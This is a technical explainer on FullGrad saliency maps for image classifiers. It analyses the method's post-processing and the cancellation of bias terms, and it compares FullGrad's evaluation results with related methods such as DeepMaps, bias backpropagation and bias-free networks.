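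## How FullGrad builds one pixel map from every layer

For a 224 by 224 image, the full-gradient decomposition of VGG-16 consists of about 13.7 million numbers. FullGrad condenses them into one saliency value for each of the 50,176 pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret call the result approximate because they proved that no single map can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. FullGrad uses only a few simple operations to condense the numbers, but these determine much of what the map shows, including whether the biases directly affect it.

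### The algorithm

The published formula adds one map for the input and one for every channel of every convolutional layer:

$$M(x) = \psi\big(x\odot\nabla_xS_c\big) + \sum_l\sum_k\psi\big(B^l_k\big), \qquad B^l_{k,ij} = b^l_k\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z^l_{k,ij}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two grids position by position, $l$ runs over the convolutional layers and $k$ over the channels of each layer. $B^l_k$ is the bias-gradient map of one channel, and $z$ is a unit's value before the ReLU. The function $\psi$, which Srinivas and Fleuret call post-processing, takes absolute values, rescales and enlarges. A program computes the map in seven steps:

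1. It runs the image through the network once to obtain the class score.
2. It runs one backward pass from the class score to the pixels. The pass goes through every layer, so it yields the derivative for every hidden unit as well as for every pixel.
3. It multiplies each channel's grid of derivatives by the channel's bias, and the input-gradient by the image. In a network with batch normalization, the bias includes the implicit part.
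4. It takes the absolute value at every position.
5. It rescales each grid so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
6. It enlarges each grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells.
7. It adds all the grids.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes the rescaling as

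$$\mathrm{rescale}(a) = \frac{a-\min(a)}{\max(a)-\min(a)}.$$

Suppose a channel has a bias of 0.5 and derivatives of 0.2, −0.4, 0 and 0.1 at its four positions. The bias-gradients are 0.1, −0.2, 0 and 0.05. Taking absolute values and rescaling gives 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.25.

FullGrad needs the same two passes through the network as the input-gradient. Enlarging all 4,224 channels of VGG-16 separately would produce 212 million values. Because interpolation is linear, a program can get the same result by adding each layer's rescaled channels first and enlarging only the sum, which takes 13 enlargements instead of 4,224.

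Idiap, the Swiss research institute where Srinivas and Fleuret worked, released the reference implementation, *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019). One function returns the input-gradient and the bias-gradients for a chosen class, and another returns the finished map. When a user loads a network, the code automatically checks the decomposition for completeness, but it does not check the map.

### What the map loses

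Taking absolute values removes the signs, as it does in the input-gradient map, so FullGrad cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer feared that the maps might look good without being specific to the class, as had happened with guided backpropagation. The same reviewer showed why keeping the signs can mislead. For example, if $y = 10 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-x)$ with $b = 4$ and $x = 3$, then $y = 9$. Raising $x$ raises $y$, and the input term is 3. But the term for $b$ is −4, and a signed map would add it at the position of $x$. The total there would be −1, so $x$ would wrongly appear to lower the output.

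Rescaling removes differences in magnitude between channels. Even if the derivatives in one channel are a thousand times smaller than in another, both channels range from 0 to 1 afterwards. Srinivas and Fleuret intended this. They found that it gave the sharpest maps, and they explain that it lets each channel "vote independently" on the importance of each position. A channel that matters equally everywhere has a range of zero, so subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range gives zero divided by zero.

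FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers because those layers have no spatial grid. In VGG-16, these are the 8,192 biases of the two hidden fully connected layers and the output bias of the class. The omission weakens one of the theoretical arguments for the method. The full-gradient terms must change whenever the class score does, but changing the output bias changes the score without changing the FullGrad map. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for the parameter-randomization test to be run, but the published experiments do not include it.

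The map also loses completeness. Wang and colleagues name the missing biases and the enlargement as the two departures from the theory. Enlarging a 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies its total by about 256, though a program could correct this by dividing by that factor. Taking absolute values and rescaling do more damage because a user cannot undo them from the finished map.

The map also lacks weak dependence, but only because the input term changes with $x$ inside a linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret mention that leaving out the multiplication by $x$ would change which of the two properties the map satisfies. That version has weak dependence because all its terms are constant within a region.

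### How local a bias-gradient is

Adding the maps position by position makes sense only if the value at each position concerns the pixels around it. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that it does because, for a filter of width $2k+1$, the bias-gradient at position $i$ depends only on the input values from $i-k$ to $i+k$ and therefore captures the importance of this group of values. In slides about the method, Srinivas (2019) accordingly describes FullGrad as measuring a pixel's importance at several receptive fields.

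This is true of the unit's activation but not generally of its bias-gradient. The bias-gradient is a constant multiplied by the derivative of the class score, and that derivative depends on which ReLUs are active in all the later layers, where units also take input from other parts of the image.

A network with two pixels is enough to show the difference. The first layer has a filter one pixel wide, with a weight and a bias of 1, and the output compares the two positions:

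$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+1), \qquad S = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

| Image | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Bias-gradient at position 1 | Bias-gradient at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch for position 1 contains only the first pixel, which is 2 in both images. The activation there is 3 both times, but the bias-gradient falls from 1 to 0 because the second pixel switches off the output unit.

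The claim holds when everything after the unit's own ReLU is linear, as in the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each feature map and feeds the averages into the class score. Otherwise, the position of a bias-gradient shows where the unit's receptive field lies, and its size shows how much the whole network, in its current state, depends on that unit. This isn't necessarily a defect, since a wheel may well matter more to the class "bicycle" when the photograph also contains a frame and handlebars.

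The position is also only approximate. A unit in conv5_3 has a theoretical receptive field 196 pixels wide, but bilinear enlargement spreads its value over only about 16 pixels in each direction. The reviewer who asked about signs suspected that adding the layers element by element, without accounting for the full receptive fields, would make the map less precise. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit most, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

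### Rescaling cancels the bias

All positions in a channel share one bias $b$. If $g$ is the channel's grid of derivatives, the grid before rescaling is $|b|\,|g|$, and $|b|$ drops out:

$$\mathrm{rescale}(|bg|) = \frac{|b|\,|g| - |b|\min|g|}{|b|\max|g| - |b|\min|g|} = \mathrm{rescale}(|g|), \qquad b \neq 0.$$

If the bias in the four-position example changes from 0.5 to −50 and the derivatives stay fixed, the result is still 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.25. The offset from batch normalization also cancels because it is constant within a channel. The implicit bias of a smooth activation function varies between positions, so it does not cancel.

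Under the published formula, a bias does not directly affect the map unless it is exactly zero. It can still affect the map indirectly by changing which units are active, which changes the derivatives. The bias part of FullGrad is therefore a sum of rescaled gradient maps from the hidden layers, even though the derivation started from the need to account for the biases.

The cancellation depends on rescaling each channel by itself. Consider a layer with two channels and three positions. Channel A has a bias of 2 and derivatives of 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and channel B has a bias of −0.1 and derivatives of 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Three plausible procedures give different layer maps:

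| Procedure | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values, rescale each channel, add (published formula) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Take absolute values, rescale the whole layer at once, add | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Add the signed channels, take absolute values, rescale | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The published formula puts the maximum at position 1, and the other two procedures put it at position 2, where channel A has its largest term. Channel A's large bias affects the result only in those two procedures.

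FullGrad implementations differ in their procedures. Grabska-Barwińska's version first adds the signed channels of a layer. The independent package keras_explainable, for the Keras deep-learning library, rescales each channel over its positions, which cancels the bias, and then averages the channels instead of summing them. Idiap describes its code as combining "layerwise gradient maps" multiplied by the bias terms, which could mean rescaling by channel or by layer. Anyone who compares published FullGrad results therefore needs to know which procedure produced them.

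Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether merging batch normalization into the preceding convolution would change the map. By the same algebra, it would if both have biases. Batch normalization multiplies a channel by one constant, so the derivatives before and after it are proportional, and the two biases produce identical rescaled grids. An unmerged layer therefore adds the same grid to the map twice instead of once. If every layer has both biases, merging halves the bias part of the map and leaves the input term unchanged.

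Absolute values and rescaling can even remove the class. In a network that averages each final feature map over $Z$ positions and gives the average a weight $w^c_k$ in the class score, the derivative in the last layer is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_{k,ij}} = \begin{cases} w^c_k/Z & \text{if the unit is active}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The class affects only the sign and size of $w^c_k$. After post-processing, the grid is 1 where the channel is active and 0 elsewhere, for every class with a non-zero weight. The last convolutional layer therefore contributes the same pattern to the FullGrad maps for cat and dog, even though Grad-CAM gets its class-specific map from this layer. Any difference between the two FullGrad maps must come from the input term or from earlier layers. VGG-16 does not have this problem because its fully connected layers give different positions in a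 channel different derivatives.

### The weight of the deep layers

After rescaling, no channel contributes more than 1 at any pixel. How much a layer can add to the map therefore depends on its number of channels, which in VGG-16 grows as the grid shrinks:

| Block | Grid | Channels in all layers of the block | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 128 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 256 | 6.1% |
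| 3 | 56 × 56 | 768 | 18.2% |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 1,536 | 36.4% |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 1,536 | 36.4% |

The two coarsest blocks contain 3,072 of the 4,224 channels, or 73 percent. The input term is a single map, or three if a program rescales each colour separately, so its fine detail has very little weight by comparison. The actual shares also depend on how evenly the values spread within each grid, because a channel with one high peak and low values elsewhere adds less overall than one with a broad maximum. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that FullGrad puts too much emphasis on low-resolution maps.

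The number of channels is a design choice that need not affect what the network computes. If an engineer duplicated every filter in a layer and halved the weights that lead out of it, each image's score would stay the same. Each copy would have half the original derivatives, but FullGrad's rescaling would restore each copy's grid to the original, so the layer would count twice. In the exact decomposition, the two copies' terms would add up to the original ones.

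Grabska-Barwińska makes one rescaled map per layer, and keras_explainable averages the channels. Both methods remove the dependence on channel count. The map still depends on how many layers each block has, and the two coarsest blocks contain six of the 13 convolutional layers, or 46 percent.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret ran the pixel-perturbation test on the ImageNet 2012 validation images, using a VGG-16 with batch normalization. For several attribution methods, blacking out the highest-ranked pixels changed the output about as much as blacking out random ones. They attribute this to the sharp edges around scattered black pixels, which disrupt the network's output wherever they occur.

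They therefore blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the absolute fractional change in the output for the network's most confident class. For example, a fall from 20 to 18 counts as 0.1. FullGrad produced a smaller change than Grad-CAM, the input-gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages input-gradients over noisy copies of the image.

One reviewer asked why removing low-ranked pixels would not also create edges. Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that their version partly separates the effect of edges from that of missing content. A map with smooth, connected low-ranked regions still has an advantage, because blacking out one block of background creates fewer edges than blacking out the same number of scattered pixels.

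The ROAR test used a nine-layer VGG-type network and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The retrained classifier's accuracy fell further with FullGrad than with Grad-CAM, the input-gradient, integrated gradients or a squared version of SmoothGrad that had been among the best methods in earlier ROAR experiments. The paper cautions that a retrained classifier can learn from cues that the original ignored, such as the positions of the missing pixels.

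The two tests complement each other because the ImageNet test concerns pixels that the map ranks as unimportant, and ROAR concerns those it ranks as important. Both used VGG-type networks, although a reviewer had suggested adding a ResNet. Neither test included a version of FullGrad without the bias terms, so the results cannot show whether its lead came from the biases or from the use of many layers.

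### Post-processing and the MNIST tests

A third experiment, digit flipping, addressed the reviewer's concern about signs. The task is to turn a handwritten 8 from the MNIST dataset into a 3 by erasing pixels that count as evidence for 8 and against 3. Performance is measured by the change in log-odds between the two digits, which should be large for a good attribution method. Srinivas and Fleuret also repeated the removal of low-ranked pixels on MNIST, where a small change in the output is better.

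Two simplified versions of FullGrad have been compared, neither of which rescales the values. One takes absolute values and enlarges the grids. The other only enlarges the grids, so the values keep their signs.

| Method | Digit flipping: change in log-odds | 50% of pixels removed: change in output | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Input-gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
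| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, unsigned | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signed | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Signed FullGrad had the highest average in digit flipping, and the unsigned version did worse than the plain input-gradient. This fits the task, which requires knowing which pixels support which digit. But the reported spreads for all methods except random removal were about 18 to 21, much larger than the gap of 1.01 between signed FullGrad and the input-gradient.

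In pixel removal, the two versions ranked in the opposite order, and integrated gradients did best. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the dataset suits integrated gradients because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and the test replaces removed pixels with black. The method's formula supports this, since it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero when the baseline is black. If the lowest-ranked pixels are already black, removing them changes nothing.

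Omitting the absolute values and the rescaling from the post-processing made the results worse on the photographs in ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Taking absolute values without rescaling worked much better than the standard version for pixel removal on MNIST, but not on the other two datasets. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing the post-processing to suit the application's evaluation measure and data.

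That advice makes the results harder to interpret. Srinivas and Fleuret say their standard post-processing suits pixel perturbation and ROAR, the same tests they use to compare FullGrad with other methods. A good result on a test that guided the design is weaker evidence than a good result on a new one. The reviewer who requested digit flipping afterwards raised the paper's score to 7, but asked for full disclosure of how the post-processing choices affected each test.

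### Simple FullGrad, Smooth FullGrad and FullGrad+

Idiap's code includes two variants. One of them, Simple FullGrad, adds up the layers' gradient maps without multiplying them by the biases. If a program rescales each channel separately, omitting the biases doesn't change the hidden-layer part of the map, except in channels whose bias is zero. If it rescales by layer, omitting them can change the map considerably, because the biases then determine how much each channel counts. Simple FullGrad is easier to implement because it doesn't require finding implicit biases.

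Smooth FullGrad applies SmoothGrad to every layer. It averages the gradient maps over noisy copies of the image and keeps the bias terms. The averaging reduces abrupt differences between neighbouring linear regions, but each copy needs its own forward and backward pass. Neither variant has a decomposition that adds up to the class score.

FullGrad+ adds the activations. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, take its definition from earlier work:

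$$\text{FullGrad+} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} x_l\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_l} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\sum_{b\in B_l} b\odot\frac{\partial S}{\partial b}$$

Here $x_0$ is the image, $x_l$ is the input to layer $l$ and $B_l$ is the set of biases in that layer. The first sum is gradient times activation at every layer, and the second contains the same bias terms as FullGrad. The formula has no absolute values or rescaling, so activations and biases with larger effects keep their larger values.

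The terms of FullGrad+ do not add up to the class score, because it counts the signal passing through the network again at each layer. In the worked example with two inputs and two hidden units, gradient times activation totals 9 at the input and 4 at the hidden layer, and the biases total −4.5, so FullGrad+ gives 8.5 for a score of 4.5. In a ReLU network without biases, the total would be $L$ times the score. The values of FullGrad+ are therefore not shares of the score, though this may not matter to users who only want to rank positions.

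LibraGrad adapts these methods to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Transformers multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the image, which breaks the full-gradient identity unless one adds implicit biases. If two functions each satisfy the identity, the gradient terms of their product add up to twice the output, and those of their quotient add up to zero. Mehri and colleagues change only the backward pass, treating the attention weights, the denominator in layer normalization and the gates in activation functions such as GELU as constants, and halving the gradient of each branch where two branches multiply each other. Across seven models, this reduced FullGrad's average completeness error from 11.0 to 0.0. In a test that removes the most important parts of the image first, where higher scores are better, the average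 for FullGrad+ rose from 40.6 to 64.2, compared with 25.4 for a random ranking. On one of the models, EVA2-S, omitting the correction for layer normalization lowered this score by 30.4 percent, while omitting all the bias terms lowered it by only 0.3 percent.

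## Whether the biases or the number of layers improve the map

Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments did not show whether FullGrad's advantage comes from the biases or from its use of many layers. Other researchers have since removed biases from maps and from whole networks, and their results mostly suggest that the advantage comes from using many layers.

### How much the biases contribute to accuracy

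Within one linear region, each class score has the form $w^\top x + c$, where each class has its own slopes $w$ and constant $c$. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how well a trained classifier does with only $w^\top x$ or only $c$. They also trained networks without biases. The table gives test accuracy in percent. FMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Trained with biases, whole score | Same network, $w^\top x$ only | Same network, $c$ only | Trained without biases |
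|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| FMNIST | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the constants alone gave 36.5 percent accuracy, far above the roughly 1 percent expected from guessing. Removing them lowered the same network's accuracy by 26.5 points. A map that ignores the constants therefore leaves out something the trained network relied on.

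The constants can do this because they depend on which ReLUs the image activates, and that pattern contains a good deal of information about the image even when the pixel values no longer enter the formula. The networks trained without biases came within 4 points of the others on all three datasets, so a network can depend heavily on its biases even when the task doesn't require them.

The 2024 review by Wang and colleagues connects the result to saturation. Deep layers often have few active ReLUs, which shrinks the gradient, so the biases account for more of the score. But the contributions of early-layer biases must pass through the same inactive units, so this argument applies mainly to biases near the output.

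### Passing the biases back to the pixels

The full-gradient decomposition gives the total of the bias terms but no rule for dividing it among the pixels. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes supply one, which they call bias backpropagation. It starts with the output bias and works down through the network:

1. Each unit divides the bias amount it holds among its inputs in the layer below.
2. Each unit in that layer adds its own bias-gradient to what it receives.
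3. The two steps repeat until everything has reached the pixels.

Each unit's shares add up to one, so the pixel values sum to $c$. Adding gradient times input then recovers the class score.

The first of their three allocation rules treats a bias as a correction. If a unit has a negative bias, its positive inputs were presumably too large, so they receive most of it. If the bias is positive, the most negative inputs receive most of it. For unit $p$ with bias $b_p$, the share of input $q$ is

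$$\alpha_{pq} = \frac{\exp(s_{pq}/T)}{\sum_r \exp(s_{pr}/T)}, \qquad s_{pq} = -\,\mathrm{sign}(b_p)\,w_{pq}x_q,$$

where only inputs with a non-zero product $w_{pq}x_q$ take part. The temperature $T$ controls how unequal the shares are, and the experiments set it to 1. The other two rules base the shares on how much each input contributes to the gradient term.

In the earlier example, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2+2)$ and $S = 3h_1-h_2+0.5$, the output unit receives 6 from $h_1$ and −2 from $h_2$ at $(1,1)$. Its bias is positive, so the rule assigns almost all of the 0.5 to $h_2$. Adding the hidden units' own bias-gradients of −3 and −2 gives totals of −3.00 for $h_1$ and −1.50 for $h_2$.

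The unit $h_1$ has a negative bias and inputs of 1 and 2, which gives $x_1$ a share of 27 percent and $x_2$ 73 percent. The unit $h_2$ has a positive bias and inputs of −1 and 1, so $x_1$ gets 88 percent and $x_2$ gets 12 percent. In total, $x_1$ receives −2.13 and $x_2$ receives −2.37. Adding these to the gradient-times-input values of 4 and 5 gives final attributions of 1.87 and 2.63, which add up to the score of 4.5.

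Other rules also satisfy completeness. Splitting each bias equally among a unit's inputs, for example, would give attributions of 1.75 and 2.75, which sum to 4.5 as well. The exponential makes the shares depend on the scale of the activations. If a unit with a negative bias has inputs of 1 and 2, they receive 27% and 73% of the bias, but with inputs of 10 and 20, the second would receive almost all of it.

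Wang, Zhou and Bilmes report that the bias maps show things the gradient misses, such as the fire behind a fireguard. On ImageNet, 55 to 59 percent of the top tenth of pixels in their bias maps did not appear in the gradient map. But if both maps use the same cut-off, two unrelated maps would differ in about 90 percent of these pixels, so the two kinds of map overlap considerably. The difference also doesn't establish that the additional pixels matter.

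In digit flipping, the method performed about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The researchers also set the biases of some layers of VGG-11 to zero while computing the map. They found that the biases of early layers mostly added noise, while those of deeper layers marked features such as the heads of dogs and birds.

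### One complete decomposition for every layer

Grabska-Barwińska questions whether the biases are needed at all. Her argument starts from the fact that the part of a ReLU network above layer $l$ is itself a ReLU network, with the activations $h^l$ as its input. The full-gradient identity therefore applies to that part as well:

$$S = \underbrace{\sum_i h^l_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial h^l_i}}_{A^l} \;+\; \sum_{m=l+1}^{L}\;\underbrace{\sum_j b^m_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial b^m_j}}_{B^m}$$

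$A^l$ is the sum of gradient times activation at layer $l$, and $B^m$ is the sum of the bias terms of layer $m$. A network with $L$ layers has $L+1$ such decompositions. For $l=0$, the activations are the pixels, and the formula is the original full-gradient decomposition. For $l=L$, there are no biases above that layer, and $A^L$ is the score.

Neighbouring decompositions differ by one layer of biases. Let $z^l = W^lh^{l-1}+b^l$ be the values before the ReLU. An inactive unit adds nothing to $A^l$. An active unit has $h=z$, and the derivative of the score is the same for both. Therefore

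$$A^l = \sum_i z^l_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z^l_i} = \sum_i (W^lh^{l-1})_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z^l_i} + \sum_i b^l_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial z^l_i} = A^{l-1} + B^l.$$

In the small example at $(1,1)$, the input total is 9. The hidden biases add −5, which gives a total of 4 at the hidden layer, and the output bias adds 0.5 to give the score. Without biases, every layer would have the same total.

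Leaving out the sum over positions turns these totals into maps. At position $(i,j)$ of a convolutional layer, with $g_{k,ij}$ for the derivative of the score in channel $k$, the activation map and the bias map are

$$a^h_{ij} = \sum_k h_{k,ij}\,g_{k,ij}, \qquad a^b_{ij} = \sum_k b_k\,g_{k,ij},$$

where $g$ is zero for inactive units in the bias map. Both maps use the same derivatives and differ only in what multiplies them. The bias is one number for the whole channel, while the activation is high where the filter found its pattern and low elsewhere. An activation map is not free of biases, because each activation includes the bias that the layer added before the ReLU.

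In a 2021 follow-up, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, in *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, give the totals for a photograph of a gazelle. A VGG-16 without batch normalization assigned it a score of 23.7 for the correct class, which divides as follows:

| Part of the decomposition | Total |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 15.7 |
| Biases of the first 12 convolutional layers | 0.3 |
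| Biases of the last convolutional layer | 4.0 |
| Biases of the fully connected layers | 3.6 |

The biases supply a third of the score, but nearly all of that comes from the last four layers. Three of these are fully connected layers, which FullGrad leaves out. The remaining large contribution comes from the last convolutional layer, whose bias map is strongest along the edges of the photograph rather than on the gazelle. A small total could result from large positive and negative values that cancel, so the totals alone do not determine how useful a layer's bias map is.

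### Removing pixels until the decision changes

To compare the maps, Grabska-Barwińska changed the pixel-perturbation test in two respects. Instead of stopping at a fixed share of pixels, her test continues until the network predicts a different class, and records how much of the image had gone by then:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_s$ is the damaged one, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. Her main version removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, it should be possible to remove many pixels before the decision changes, so $e$ should be high.

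The other change is a control for the disruption that scattered missing pixels cause wherever they are. Grabska-Barwińska repeats the removal with maps that the same method produced for other images. These borrowed maps are just as smooth or grainy, but they have nothing to do with the picture. The difference,

$$\delta e = e(\text{own map}) - e(\text{borrowed map}),$$

measures how much the map's relation to this particular image contributes. For example, if the decision changes after 30 percent of the signal has gone with the image's own map and after 20 percent with a borrowed one, $\delta e$ is 10 points.

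The control made a large difference in the version that removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Without it, VGG-16 changed its decision after losing about 4 percent of the signal whichever method ranked the pixels, so the input-gradient, FullGrad and the activation maps looked equally good. With the control, the methods ranked in the same order as when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed.

### Activations compared with biases

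In VGG-16, the activation map did better than the bias map at every layer. Comparisons paired by image gave p-values ranging from below $10^{-5}$ at layer 3 to below $10^{-130}$ at the last layer. With thousands of images, even a slight advantage can produce a tiny p-value, so the consistency across layers is better evidence than how small the p-values are.

Grabska-Barwińska then added up the rescaled activation maps, starting from the top of the network. In VGG-16, the top three layers were enough to beat her version of FullGrad, and each additional layer improved the map. With all the layers, the network could lose 15 points more of the signal than with borrowed maps. Adding gradient times input at the pixels made the map worse on both $e$ and $\delta e$, even though it is the only pixel-level term in the full-gradient decomposition.

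The results differed for ResNet-50, where the best single map came from the second-to-last layer. The average of that map and the top layer's map was about as specific to the image and allowed more removal overall, but including more layers made the result slightly worse.

Grabska-Barwińska suspects that the difference comes from how the networks shrink their grids. VGG-16 always uses max pooling, while ResNet-50 uses it only once, near the input, and otherwise applies filters that skip every other position. She measured a dip in the quality of ResNet-50's maps just before each of these later reductions, and attributes it to grid-like artefacts in the gradients. Other differences between the networks, such as shortcut connections, could also contribute.

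The biases affect Grabska-Barwińska's version of FullGrad but cancel in the published formula. Her result is therefore evidence against maps that depend on biases, but it does not show how well the published FullGrad would have performed.

Srinivas and Fleuret also used a different network, a VGG-16 with batch normalization, whose implicit biases are often large, while hers had only small explicit biases. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so the small size is not a handicap in itself. But the relative sizes of the biases determine how much each channel counts in a layer's bias map, and they could be quite different in a batch-normalized network. She also chose the number of layers with the same test whose results she reported, which favours the combinations she selected.

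### Taking the biases out of the network

Two models that compute the same function can receive different explanations if their biases differ. Grabska-Barwińska describes two ways to deal with this. One is to include the biases in the explanation, as FullGrad does. The other is to remove them from the network, which makes gradient times activation complete at every layer.

She first set all the biases to zero in more than 20 published ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy dropped to almost zero in every network with batch normalization. Of the six networks without it, which included AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, five lost less than 1 percent.

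Removing the biases from those six networks multiplied all their class scores by nearly the same factor, which was below 1. The networks became less certain but kept the classes in almost the same order. This explains how the biases could make up a third of the gazelle's score and still have little influence on the decision.

Deleting the biases of a batch-normalized network abruptly shifts the values that all later layers receive, because the bias includes the stored mean that the normalization subtracts. The networks' collapse therefore does not mean that their task requires biases. Grabska-Barwińska instead reduced the biases of ResNet-50 to zero in 200 small steps, and at each step trained the network for 200 updates to reproduce the original's outputs. The bias-free version kept more than 99 percent of the original performance, and a similar procedure fully restored the performance of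 VGG-16.

In the original ResNet-50, the totals $A^l$ for the gazelle were far from the network's score of 18.3 and negative in many layers. In the bias-free version, the total in every layer was 20.2, equal to that network's score. The signed maps also became more accurate in nearly all layers except the top two, but the unsigned maps improved much less.

A single hidden unit is enough to show how biases can reverse the sign of a layer. The function $y = x$ can take the form

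$$y = \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b) - \frac{b}{w}$$

as long as $wx+b$ stays positive. With $w=-1$ and $b=10$, an input of 3 gives an activation of 7, which contributes −7, and the constant adds 10. The hidden layer appears to count against an output that simply equals the input. Without biases, the unit would output zero for positive inputs if $w$ were negative, so $w$ has to be positive, and the layer contributes 3.

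The removal did not help the top two layers, which produce ResNet-50's best maps. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness has little effect on how well a map explains a network, and that FullGrad succeeds because it combines layers.

The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because a map of the retrained, bias-free ResNet-50 explains that network rather than the original. The early layers changed a great deal, and at the first convolutional layer the correlation between the activation maps before and after the removal was only about 0.3. The comparison is fairer for VGG-16, where the correlation was above 0.95 at every layer, but that network had hardly any biases to remove. The experiment shows that a network can match the original's accuracy without biases, but it does not show that the original made no use of them.

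### Networks trained without biases

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained networks without biases from the beginning, which avoided the problem of converting a finished network. They wanted faster attribution, because integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image, which is too slow for training methods that compute attributions at every step.

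In a bias-free ReLU network, one calculation is enough. Since $S(\alpha x) = \alpha S(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero averages the gradient over exactly these points, so

$$x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Gradient times input then has all the formal properties of integrated gradients, including completeness. Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with and without biases, and measured how far the two methods disagreed:

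| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Disagreement with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small disagreements remaining in the last column come from approximating the integral numerically. The accuracy loss is small in absolute terms, but ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more top-5 errors. Hesse and colleagues suggest the bias-free networks learn to compensate by some kind of averaging within layers, and advise users to test each architecture before removing its biases.

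The 97.8 percent for VGG-16 is compatible with Grabska-Barwińska's finding that biases matter little there, because integrated gradients scales the image down to zero. As the pixel values shrink, the biases stay the same size and switch more and more of the ReLUs, even if they had little influence at the original image.

Bias-free networks also keep their predictions when an image loses contrast, because multiplying the input by a constant multiplies all the scores by the same constant. But an input of zero always produces scores of zero. In a test that blurred the least important pixels of each image first, gradient times input on the bias-free AlexNet matched integrated gradients, with a remaining class score of 7.38 for both, compared with 3.81 for random rankings. The test did not include gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so it does not show how much the biases had harmed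 that method.

### DeepMaps

The 2021 follow-up turned Grabska-Barwińska's proposal into a named method, DeepMaps. It computes the activation map of each layer, applies FullGrad's post-processing $\psi$ to it and adds up the layers:

$$M = \sum_{l=l_0}^{L}\psi\Big(\sum_k h^l_k\odot g^l_k\Big)$$

The channels keep their signs until after the inner sum, so evidence for and against the class can cancel within a layer. Every layer then counts equally, however many channels it has. Unlike Grad-CAM, DeepMaps keeps a separate gradient for every position.

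This time, the comparison used the published FullGrad formula, with each channel rescaled separately, and 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Removing pixels at random changed VGG-16's decision after about 20 percent of the image was removed. When the most important pixels were removed first, the decision changed after about 10 percent with DeepMaps and after 12 to 14 percent with the input-gradient, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. When the least important pixels were removed first, the decision changed after 60 percent on average with DeepMaps. DeepMaps also ranked first on the score-based measure that Srinivas and Fleuret used.

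In the follow-up, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues were more critical of the borrowed-map control than the 2020 paper had been. If more than half of an image can be removed without changing the decision, the unimportant regions of two images will often overlap, particularly because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the middle. A borrowed map may therefore also score well. They recommend the control when the most important pixels are removed first, but not when the least important are. This weakens the main measure of the 2020 experiments, although the version Grabska-Barwińska now prefers had given similar results.

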